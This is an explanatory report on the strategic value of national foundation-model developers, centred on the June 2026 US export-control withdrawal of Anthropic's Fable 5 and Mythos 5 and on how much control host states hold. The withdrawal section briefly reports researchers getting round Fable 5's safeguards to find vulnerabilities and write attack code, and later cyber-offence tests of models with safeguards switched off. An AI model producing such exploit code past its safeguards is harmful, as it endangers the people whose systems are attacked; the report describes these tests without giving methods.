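# The strategic value of national and regional foundation-model developers, and how to assess it

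## Models, developers and what strategic value means

A foundation model is a large AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks, such as answering questions, writing software or translating. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, introduced the term for systems that are central to what people build on them but incomplete on their own. A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make the most capable ones. Governments elsewhere have begun funding developers in their own countries. In October 2026 Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion to an equity stake in Cohere, a Toronto company. Prime Minister Mark Carney called the stake "an investment in choice, in security" in the official announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign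 AI* (2026).

Such spending is usually called sovereign AI. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, defines the term as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which covers anything from a preference for local suppliers to an attempt at self-sufficiency. According to the paper, no country can be fully self-sufficient, including the United States and China, because the supply chains cross too many borders. The paper is mostly about middle powers, countries that cannot compete with those two in AI but still want a say in how the technology develops. For them, the practical question is what a domestic developer adds when much of what it needs will still come from abroad.

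### Training, weights and inference

A model is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a program feeds the model text, code and images, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Further training, using human ratings and tasks with checkable answers, turns the model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long jobs by itself. The developer ends up with a file containing the weights. Running the model to get answers is called inference.

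Training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. The French developer Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The model has one trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at any one step. At one byte per weight, the file is about a terabyte, which is too large for a single chip's memory but fits on one or two servers. One ministry could therefore run a copy on perhaps a dozen chips, although serving millions of people would take thousands. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) likewise notes that building a model takes immense resources, while using or adapting one often takes far fewer.

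Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power (compute) can run it, so the decision to publish the weights matters a great deal. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Models are classed separately by capability. Frontier models are the most capable at a given date, and near-frontier models trail them by months.

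Adapting an existing model falls between building one and merely using one, and much of what governments present as national AI is adaptation. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) gives several examples. Taiwan spent $7.4 million on TAIDE, a version of Meta's open-weight Llama trained further on Taiwanese government and media text. Singapore built the first version of its SEA-LION models from scratch, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, then based the second on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma. The first version was better than GPT-4, OpenAI's far larger model, at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages, but worse overall. Adaptation is cheap because another developer has already paid for the initial training, but according to the Stanford report, adapted models inherit the defects of the model they are based on.

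### Three ways to use a model

A government department can access a model in three ways, which differ in who can stop the department from using it.

| Way of using the model | Where it runs | Who can cut it off | What the user supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a service from the developer | The developer's machines, or machines it rents | The developer, its own suppliers, or a government with authority over them | A connection and a contract |
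| Through a cloud provider | The provider's data centre, sometimes inside the user's country | The provider, the developer, or a government with authority over either | A contract, and often extra fees for local controls |
| From downloaded weights | The user's own machines | No outsider can switch off the copy, though new versions and spare chips may stop coming | Chips, power and engineers |

The middle row covers several different arrangements. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) sorts the American "sovereign" clouds by who operates them. In some, the American company runs everything and adds technical controls, such as encryption keys that the customer holds. In others, a local firm operates American technology. For example, the French defence group Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software. Armies and intelligence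 services buy installations with no link to the provider's global network.

Running downloaded weights also takes more work than the table shows. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that a model needs monitoring, correction and retraining for as long as it is in use, and that each update or link to an outside service can reintroduce a foreign dependency.

### The layers beneath a model

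A model developer is one layer of the AI industry. It relies on the layers below for chips, data centres, power, training data and the people who know how to put these together. In the layers above, hosts distribute the models and other companies build products on them.

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. This dependence allowed American export controls to delay Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount. Data centres are nearly as concentrated. The United States and China together control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*. Data and talent are more widely spread, and a country with its own language has text, speech and speakers that a foreign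 company may not have collected.

National developers therefore depend on foreign technology more often than their marketing suggests. The United Arab Emirates trained its Falcon models from scratch, but on Amazon's cloud. Mistral owns its data centres but fills them with Nvidia chips. Meinhardt and colleagues examined smaller companies that market their products as sovereign and found notable foreign dependencies in every case. They concluded that "sovereign" tends to refer to where a system runs and under whose law, much more than to where its parts come from. Partial exceptions include Japan, which trained its Fugaku-LLM on a supercomputer with Fujitsu processors, and the Korean company Upstage, which works with a domestic chip designer, FuriosaAI.

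Singh and Sengupta try to put this dependence between layers into a formula. They score a country's data (*D*) and compute (*C*) from 0 to 1 and write its control over models as

*M* = min{1, 1 − e^(−*ax*) + *θDC*}

where *x* is spending on models, *a* is how efficiently the country turns money into capacity, and *θ* is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Because *D* and *C* multiply, a shortage of either wastes the other. With *θ* at 0.5 and good data (0.8), a country with hardly any compute (0.1) gets a bonus of 0.04, and one with plenty (0.8) gets 0.32. The rest of the formula is less convincing. The term 1 − e^(−*ax*) climbs towards 1 on model spending alone, so a country with no chips at all could, on paper, buy itself almost complete control. Singh and Sengupta write themselves that model control is hard to achieve when data or compute lags, and a formula that multiplied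 all the ingredients together would fit that remark better.

### The developers in late 2026

Three American companies lead. OpenAI makes the GPT models and also sells national packages, with 18 "OpenAI for Countries" projects under way by June 2026. Anthropic makes Claude, and fell out with the US Department of War after refusing to allow certain military uses. Google makes Gemini and has its own cloud and chips. All three keep the weights of their best models private. Two other American firms, Meta and Nvidia, matter here because they publish the weights of their Llama and Nemotron models. Most efforts to adapt a model to a local language still start from American open weights.

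The strongest open-weight models come from China. Their developers include DeepSeek, a laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund; Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud group that makes the Qwen models; and the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which make Kimi and GLM. Mistral's launch announcement for Large 4 gives a fair idea of their standing, because the company claims a clear lead over every open-weight model from the United States or Europe but claims only to be competitive with the best in the world.

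Elsewhere the field is thinner, and states are involved nearly everywhere.

- France has Mistral, which raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, as it announced in Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. It put the weights of Large 4 online at the end of October. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes a pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.
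- Canada and Germany are about to share Cohere, which builds models for companies and governments. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported in September that the merged firm would have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with closing expected before the end of the year if regulators agree. In return for Canada's money, Cohere must stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada, create 1,000 technical jobs there and commit C$1.7 billion to computing in the country by 2030.
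- South Korea runs a state contest, with LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage still in it. The government lends the teams Nvidia chips, about 1,000 in the coming round.
- Japan combines industrial investors with public money. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April on a joint venture involving SoftBank and Sony, for which a state agency has set aside around one trillion yen (some $6.3 billion). Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* describes Noetra, a company with 44 investors and an eye on robots.
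- India chose Sarvam AI to build a national model under its IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about $1.1 billion that also pays for shared compute.
- The United Arab Emirates has the Falcon models and Core42, the infrastructure arm of the Abu Dhabi group G42.
- Saudi Arabia has HUMAIN, a state-backed company that develops Arabic models.

In August 2026 the ministry dropped Motif Technologies, a small late entrant, from the Korean contest. Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* reported that Motif had scored highest of the four teams on a widely used international index of model capability, with 47 points against 37, 35 and 31 for the three survivors. But benchmarks made up only 40 of the contest's 100 marks, with 35 for expert judgement and 25 for users' verdicts, and Asia Business Daily quoted the vice minister attributing the loss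 to usability. The weights are debatable, but the ministry was right to treat a model's capability score and its usefulness to the country as separate things. The ministry also has doubts about the survivors. Money Today (2026) reported that it was considering a major restructuring of the project because the gap to the frontier was so large.

### Strategic value as a difference

A developer's strategic value is what a state can do or resist because it hosts that developer, beyond what it could with its next-best alternative. The alternative is whatever the state would use if the developer did not exist, whether a foreign service, a cloud contract, an open-weight model on its own machines, or some mixture. The quality of the developer's model is only one factor in this comparison.

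Two invented countries have governments that each want AI to do 100 tasks. The first country has an excellent company whose model can do 90 of them. Its government can also buy a foreign model that can do 95, so in an ordinary year the company adds nothing except perhaps a better price, since the foreign seller knows the government could walk away. If the foreign supplier withdraws, the government could run an open-weight model on its own machines and do 80 tasks, so the national company should add ten. But the company rents all its computing from a cloud provider in the same foreign country, so a single order there stops both the foreign model and the company's, and the company again adds nothing.

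The second country's company is much weaker, and its model can do only 70 tasks. But the model runs inside the defence ministry, on a network that no foreign service can reach, and the company's engineers have security clearance. Without the company, the ministry would have only an open-weight model that can do 40 tasks and that nobody there knows how to adapt or maintain. The company is therefore worth 30 tasks, even without a crisis. If the ministry then hired a capable team that got the open model up to 68, the company's value would fall to two, even though its own model was no worse than before.

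Real tasks differ in importance, and nobody can count them this neatly. The calculation also leaves out the company's cost. Still, any claim that a national developer matters has to give both numbers in the subtraction, and public announcements tend to give only one.

Governments and their advisers make three main claims for the value of a home developer. On supply, they argue that a domestic company keeps AI available when foreign providers raise prices, change their terms or pull out, as happened when American models were withdrawn in June 2026. Australia's national science agency, which Chavez quotes, worried about foreign models "made too costly, inaccessible or abruptly changed in some way". On security, they argue that a home developer gives armed forces, intelligence services and cyber defenders models they can use and inspect on their own terms. Chavez noticed in 2024 that very few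 governments mentioned this in public, but suspected that it was in the background. On standards, they argue that a state with a developer may have more influence when countries negotiate rules for AI, and that its language and values may be reflected in models that other people use.

The two main counterarguments are both that a state has a good alternative to a domestic developer. If good open-weight models are free to download, a state can have its own copy of a model without a domestic company to build it. And if cloud contracts can keep data in the country and put local staff in charge, a state may get most of the control it wants, along with better models than any domestic firm could offer. OpenAI, which sells access to its models, makes a similar argument when it tells governments that owning a model is out of reach for most countries and that they should aim for well-adapted access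 instead.

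## Whether a domestic developer protects supply

The claim that a domestic developer protects supply rests on an argument from the study of banking and the internet. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman looked at global networks that had grown around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub has power over everyone who relies on it. The state can cut off an opponent, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. The state can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

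Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, apply this to AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request, and the host state (the state whose law governs the developer) can order it to refuse. The developer's machines may also keep a record of what people ask, which would be useful to an intelligence service. For example, Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to accept 30 days of data storage so that it could investigate misuse, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

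Banks use SWIFT because other banks do, so a bank that loses access has almost no alternative. But people use a leading AI model because it is good, and if they lose access they can switch to the next best one. The harm from a cut-off is therefore the gap in quality between the lost model and the best one still available, and a domestic developer protects supply only by narrowing that gap.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

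On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws. The European Union hoped to be among the users. Anthropic had offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

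At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it did so without one, as News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Businesses that used the models through a large cloud provider also lost access, because the legal duty fell on the developer, not the cloud company.

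Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic answered in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls later told Congress that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

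On 26 June Lutnick relaxed the order for Mythos 5 only. He exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. He could change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all American (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

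Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations could not yet count on getting Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still working out with the government which international partners could have it. In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

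Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also stopped more harmless coding requests. Users in other countries regained access on terms that Anthropic and a single government had agreed between themselves.

### The legal basis

Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell a single company, with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had already used the tool to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

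- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observes that nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

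It is also doubtful that anything was exported. A customer in Paris who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, and the weights never leave the servers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using American cloud software from abroad is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that existing law does not cover it. Commerce could argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival might copy a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code.

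An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. The merits of the case made no difference to foreign users in the meantime, because the order took effect within hours and a court could not have ruled nearly as fast.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

American officials had already designed a much more elaborate system of control, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department released on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office (King & Spalding, *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, 2025). It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies would have had easy access to advanced chips, countries under an arms embargo almost none, and all others a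 quota. The framework was also the first American rule to control model weights. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect.

The framework treated allies far better than the June 2026 order did. Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and AI Models* lists Canada, France, Germany and Japan in the framework's trusted group. Seventeen months later, all four lost access to Fable 5, so their place in that group did not protect them.

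The controls would also have reached some domestic developers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes a clause under which they could cover weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries had an exception. The United Arab Emirates was not one of those countries, so a company in Abu Dhabi that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips might have needed an American licence to send its own weights to a customer in another country. India and the Emirates would also have faced quotas on the chips their developers need.

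### How allied governments reacted

When the G7 leaders met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, most of them wanted access back. Britain had asked the White House for an exemption over the previous weekend and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called for close coordination with Washington so that all countries could benefit. Several delegations talked to Lutnick about exempting "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

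The French president, Emmanuel Macron, was harsher in public. Newsday (2026) reported that he welcomed the American admission that such models can be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. French politicians from the far right to the far left drew similar conclusions, and Jordan Bardella of the National Rally called for support for Mistral. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quoted Canada's Mark Carney as saying, more generally, "It is never a good idea to have one option." His government bought its stake in Cohere four months later.

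The European Commission avoided a quarrel and asked for closer collaboration on frontier models, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said, though, that the affair illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that security measures should not discriminate against partners. On 1 July he said the Commission was still seeking access to Mythos and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan. GPT-5.5-Cyber came from OpenAI, a US company, so the US Commerce Department could have blocked it too with another letter.

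Much of the European commentary called the order a "kill switch" against Europe. Théodore Christakis, who studies AI regulation at the University of Grenoble Alpes, disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He notes that officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for all users. When it refused, they had no obvious power to ban Americans from using an American product, but they could use export law, which treats foreigners differently from Americans. On this reading, officials barred foreign nationals because that was what the law allowed, not because they planned to act against allies.

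That account is persuasive for 12 June but less so for 26 June, because by then Commerce could choose whom to let back in, and it chose only American organisations. Intent also matters less to a government planning its supply than to a diplomat, because a hospital in Lyon that loses access to a model is harmed just as much whether or not Washington intended it.

### What users lost

The withdrawal lasted 18 days and affected two models that were three days old when it began. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* confirmed at the time. So did OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and all the open-weight models. Some businesses had adopted the new models quickly enough to have their work interrupted, and Woodward and Rogoyski stress that they had no contractual remedy. But on 13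 June most foreign users could still do everything they had been doing on 8 June.

Their loss was the difference in capability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of general capability. For everyday work, the difference was probably modest. In Anthropic's own tests, the older models did as well as Fable 5 even on the tasks that alarmed the government, but Anthropic had an interest in that result.

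The loss was larger for cyber-defence specialists who had been using Mythos 5 or were about to. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. But many foreign institutions lost access they were expecting rather than a tool they already used. Reuters reported that no European bank had received Mythos as of 16 June.

The delay to GPT-5.6 was a milder problem. OpenAI had not yet put the model on general sale, so customers kept the models they had while they waited. A domestic developer is little help against such a delay unless it is very close to the frontier. If its lag (the time it takes to match a level of capability the frontier has reached) is six months, and the foreign model arrives three weeks late, customers still get the foreign model first.

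### Whether Mistral or Cohere would have filled the gap

A French or Canadian ministry that lost access to Fable 5 could have switched to its national developer, Mistral or Cohere. Switching would have been worthwhile only if the developer's model was better than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were still available, or if the ministry had another reason to avoid them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the 50 top-ranked foundation models all came from the United States or China. It is therefore fairly clear that Mistral's and Cohere's models were not close in capability to the ones still available, let alone to those that had been lost.

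Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, said at the G7 that the group should aim to produce both the most capable AI and the second most capable, by which he meant staying ahead of China.

Mistral's Large 4, which came out too late for the crisis, does not change the result for cyber defence. Mistral claims only that it is competitive with the best open-weight models, so Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which British and American government institutes tested in July, is a reasonable guide. One test asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full break-in, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. The institutes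 had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Still, an open-weight model of this class would not have replaced Mythos 5 for a security team that had lost it.

Switching quickly was also difficult. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check internal policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules and validation procedures before moving work to another model. A large organisation could easily spend most of 18 days on these checks, so in a short cut-off a fallback helps only those who already have it running.

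The withdrawal of June 2026 was a narrow one, though, and a national developer would matter more in a wider one.

| What the supplier state stops | What users could turn to | What Mistral or Cohere would add |
|---|---|---|
| One company's newest models, as in June 2026 | The company's older models and its American rivals | Nothing in capability |
| All of one company's models | Its American rivals and open-weight models | Very little, except for customers who already use them |
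| All American AI services | Open-weight models and non-American developers | A working service, with engineers to support it |
| All American AI services and new chips | Whatever runs on machines already installed | The same at first, then less as demand grows and machines wear out |

In the bottom two rows, users would be choosing between a national company and an open-weight model they run themselves. The national company would have the advantage of existing machines, staff and customers, but it would run short of capacity very quickly. At about a dozen chips for each copy, the 3,800 chips that Mistral used to train Large 4 could run around 300 copies. That might be enough for the French ministries and the operators of power grids, hospitals and railways, but not for all the European companies that had been using American services the day before. Protecting supply in a serious crisis would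 therefore mean deciding beforehand who gets the national model, and holding far more chips than a developer needs in a normal year.

No American ally has experienced anything like what the bottom two rows describe. Such events are easier to imagine after June 2026, because the Commerce Department now has a tested method that works in an evening. But 18 days without two models is weak evidence that Washington would cut its allies off from everything.

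### Whether foreign revenue restrains the supplier

A wider cut-off would be expensive for the United States, which is one reason to doubt it would happen. American developers earn a growing share of their income abroad, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe the relationship as a co-dependency that makes withdrawal commercially unattractive. Macron warned the Americans at Evian that their AI companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light. Anthropic had particular reason to worry because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

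Anthropic's interest in revenue did not stop the order, as Woodward and Rogoyski themselves point out. The company wanted to keep selling Fable 5 and had reportedly refused a request to withdraw it voluntarily, but the government overruled it with a single letter. A foreign customer who relied on that commercial interest would have judged the company correctly and still lost the model.

Revenue may explain why the episode was short. Rozenshtein, writing three days after the letter, thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. If so, foreign revenue gives little protection against a sudden, narrow order but more against a long or general one. A national developer would also be most useful against a long or general order.

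The strength of this restraint depends on customers' alternatives. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. He also thought Chinese open-weight models would be an attractive backup for some uses. CEPA's *Mythos Danger False Alarm* finds that European and Asian customers have begun looking for other suppliers. A strong developer in Europe or Canada could in principle add to that pressure by making American threats to withhold access less credible, which would protect even people who never use its models. But those models would need to be good enough for large customers to switch to, and in June 2026 Mistral's and Cohere's were not.

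Supply can also narrow without any order. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American bodies had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Britain has one of the most respected testing institutes in the world and is a close ally of the United States, but it has no frontier developer of its own.

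### The precedent of GPS and Galileo

Allies have paid before to duplicate an American service. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation system less accurate than the military one, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that friendly states will duplicate a service that everyone depends on and one state controls, because they can never fully believe a promise to keep it running. They think AI is a harder case because private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors stand between the supplier's government and the dependent state's.

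The comparison with Galileo explains the politics of sovereign AI well. Europe paid for Galileo before any cut-off from GPS, and with Fable 5 a cut-off had already occurred. The comparison is a less reliable guide to what the money will buy. Galileo is about as accurate as GPS, so a European who loses GPS loses very little. Most phones use both systems together, so Galileo also improves the service while GPS is available. A national AI model that trails the frontier is a worse substitute for the models it would replace, and it does not improve the service while those models are available.

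Satellite navigation also goes out of date more slowly than AI. A satellite that gives a good position today will still give one in ten years. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that matched the frontier once would have to pay several times as much to match it again. The European Union's members also built Galileo together, whereas France, Germany and others each support their own AI companies.

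Woodward and Rogoyski argue that an export control can do harm for months or years before it collapses, particularly while capabilities are improving quickly. Some governments may still prefer to wait for the controls to fail. The United States, for example, restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge spread through research papers and free software.

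A state can get closer to Galileo if it aims at a fixed level of capability instead of the frontier. About every eight months, better training methods alone halve the computing needed to reach a given level, a roughly 23-fold reduction over three years. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Many countries could afford to keep such a model permanently in reserve. It could keep translation, document searches and routine office work going if every foreign service stopped, though it would not have been a substitute for Fable 5.

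## How much control the host state has

A reserve model is useful in a crisis only if the government can direct the company that runs it, for example by telling it to serve hospitals before advertisers. The government must also be able to stop anyone else from directing the company, such as a foreign parent, a foreign government or a new owner. It may lack both powers even if the company's head office is in the capital.

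### The ties between a state and a developer

A developer's legal home, managers, shareholders, engineers and machines can all be in different countries, and each gives a government a different kind of power. Politicians tend to blur these differences when they speak of a French or a Canadian developer.

| Tie | What it lets a government do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Apply company, export and emergency law to the developer itself, and screen takeovers | Owners can move the legal home unless a law or contract prevents it |
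| Headquarters | Question, and if necessary prosecute, the people who take decisions | Managers may answer to a parent company abroad |
| Ownership | Vote on directors and major changes | A small stake carries little weight without special rights |
| Staff | Grant security clearances, and call on expertise in an emergency | Engineers can resign or emigrate |
| Weights | Keep a copy running even if the company fails, is sold or refuses to help | Copies in other countries are out of reach |
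| Compute | Order the operator to keep machines on or switch them off | A foreign operator may have to obey its own government too |

Most of a government's power to forbid a developer from doing something comes from the developer being incorporated in its country. In June 2026, Lutnick stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners by sending it a letter. He didn't need shares in the company or a seat on its board, because it was an American company subject to American export law.

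Ownership matters partly because an owner is subject to its own government's laws. Under the American CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, a US company that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. Some governments therefore block foreign acquisitions. In May 2026 the Dutch investment-screening bureau blocked a deal worth only about €100 million, in which the American company Kyndryl would have bought Solvinity, the cloud provider behind the Dutch digital identity system, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*.

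A copy of the weights on the government's own machines is the most dependable form of control, because it does not require the company's cooperation. A government could also ask for escrow, in which a third party holds the weights and releases them if, for example, the company goes bankrupt or a foreign buyer takes over. But the copy would slowly go out of date, and the government would still need engineers who understood it.

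### Google DeepMind and the United Kingdom

DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its research group in California, to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and many of the researchers work from London. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns all of Google DeepMind, so Britain has no frontier developer of its own, although it hosts the head office of one.

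British ministers have some power over the company. British employment, tax and export law applies to its London operations. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 also lets ministers block or attach conditions to the purchase of companies and sensitive technology, including AI. But the act came into force in 2022 and covers only deals made since November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to undo a sale from 2014.

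If British ministers told Google DeepMind to reserve Gemini for the country's hospitals in an emergency, they could put pressure on its London managers, but Alphabet would make the final decision. Google also trains and runs Gemini on its own infrastructure in several countries, so an order covering the machines in Britain would not affect the rest of the service.

The American government is in a far stronger position. A letter to Google like the one Lutnick sent to Anthropic would apply to Gemini. The June order at first covered Anthropic's foreign employees. If an order to Google did the same, British researchers in London might need an American licence to use a model they had helped to build.

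Hosting Google DeepMind did not visibly help Britain in June 2026, when the White House rejected Britain's request for an exemption from the Anthropic order. It does give Britain a large group of people who know how to build frontier models. Some of them could join a national project if Google's services disappeared, but they would start without Google's weights or chips, so the benefit would take years rather than weeks to appear.

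### Canada's stake in Cohere

Canada's main developer, Cohere, is incorporated and headquartered in the country, and in October 2026 the government decided to buy part of the company for up to C$1.6 billion. The investment comes with the conditions on incorporation, headquarters, jobs and computing described earlier. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, Cohere must also fund research partnerships in Canada, create openings for students and recent graduates, and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress.

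None of these published conditions concerns control of the models, such as priority for Canadian ministries in a shortage, escrow of the weights or a government veto over a sale. Such terms may have been agreed privately. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose what had been agreed. Opposition politicians asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have, and what would happen if the company were sold or broke its promises.

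*'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion, and cites a Bloomberg valuation of US$20.5 billion that excludes the new money. The two valuations agree if the Canadian figure includes the full C$7 billion. The government's C$1.6 billion would then buy about 4.5 per cent of the company (1.6 ÷ 35.7). If no one else invested, the share would still be only 5.3 per cent (1.6 ÷ 30.3).

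Some public money was already invested in Cohere. Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) lists the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and a public-sector pension fund among the investors. These holdings probably add little to the government's control. Canadian company law generally requires two-thirds of the votes cast for a fundamental change such as a merger, so a shareholder needs more than a third to block one alone. With around 5 per cent, the government would need a golden share, which carries a veto over named decisions, to do so.

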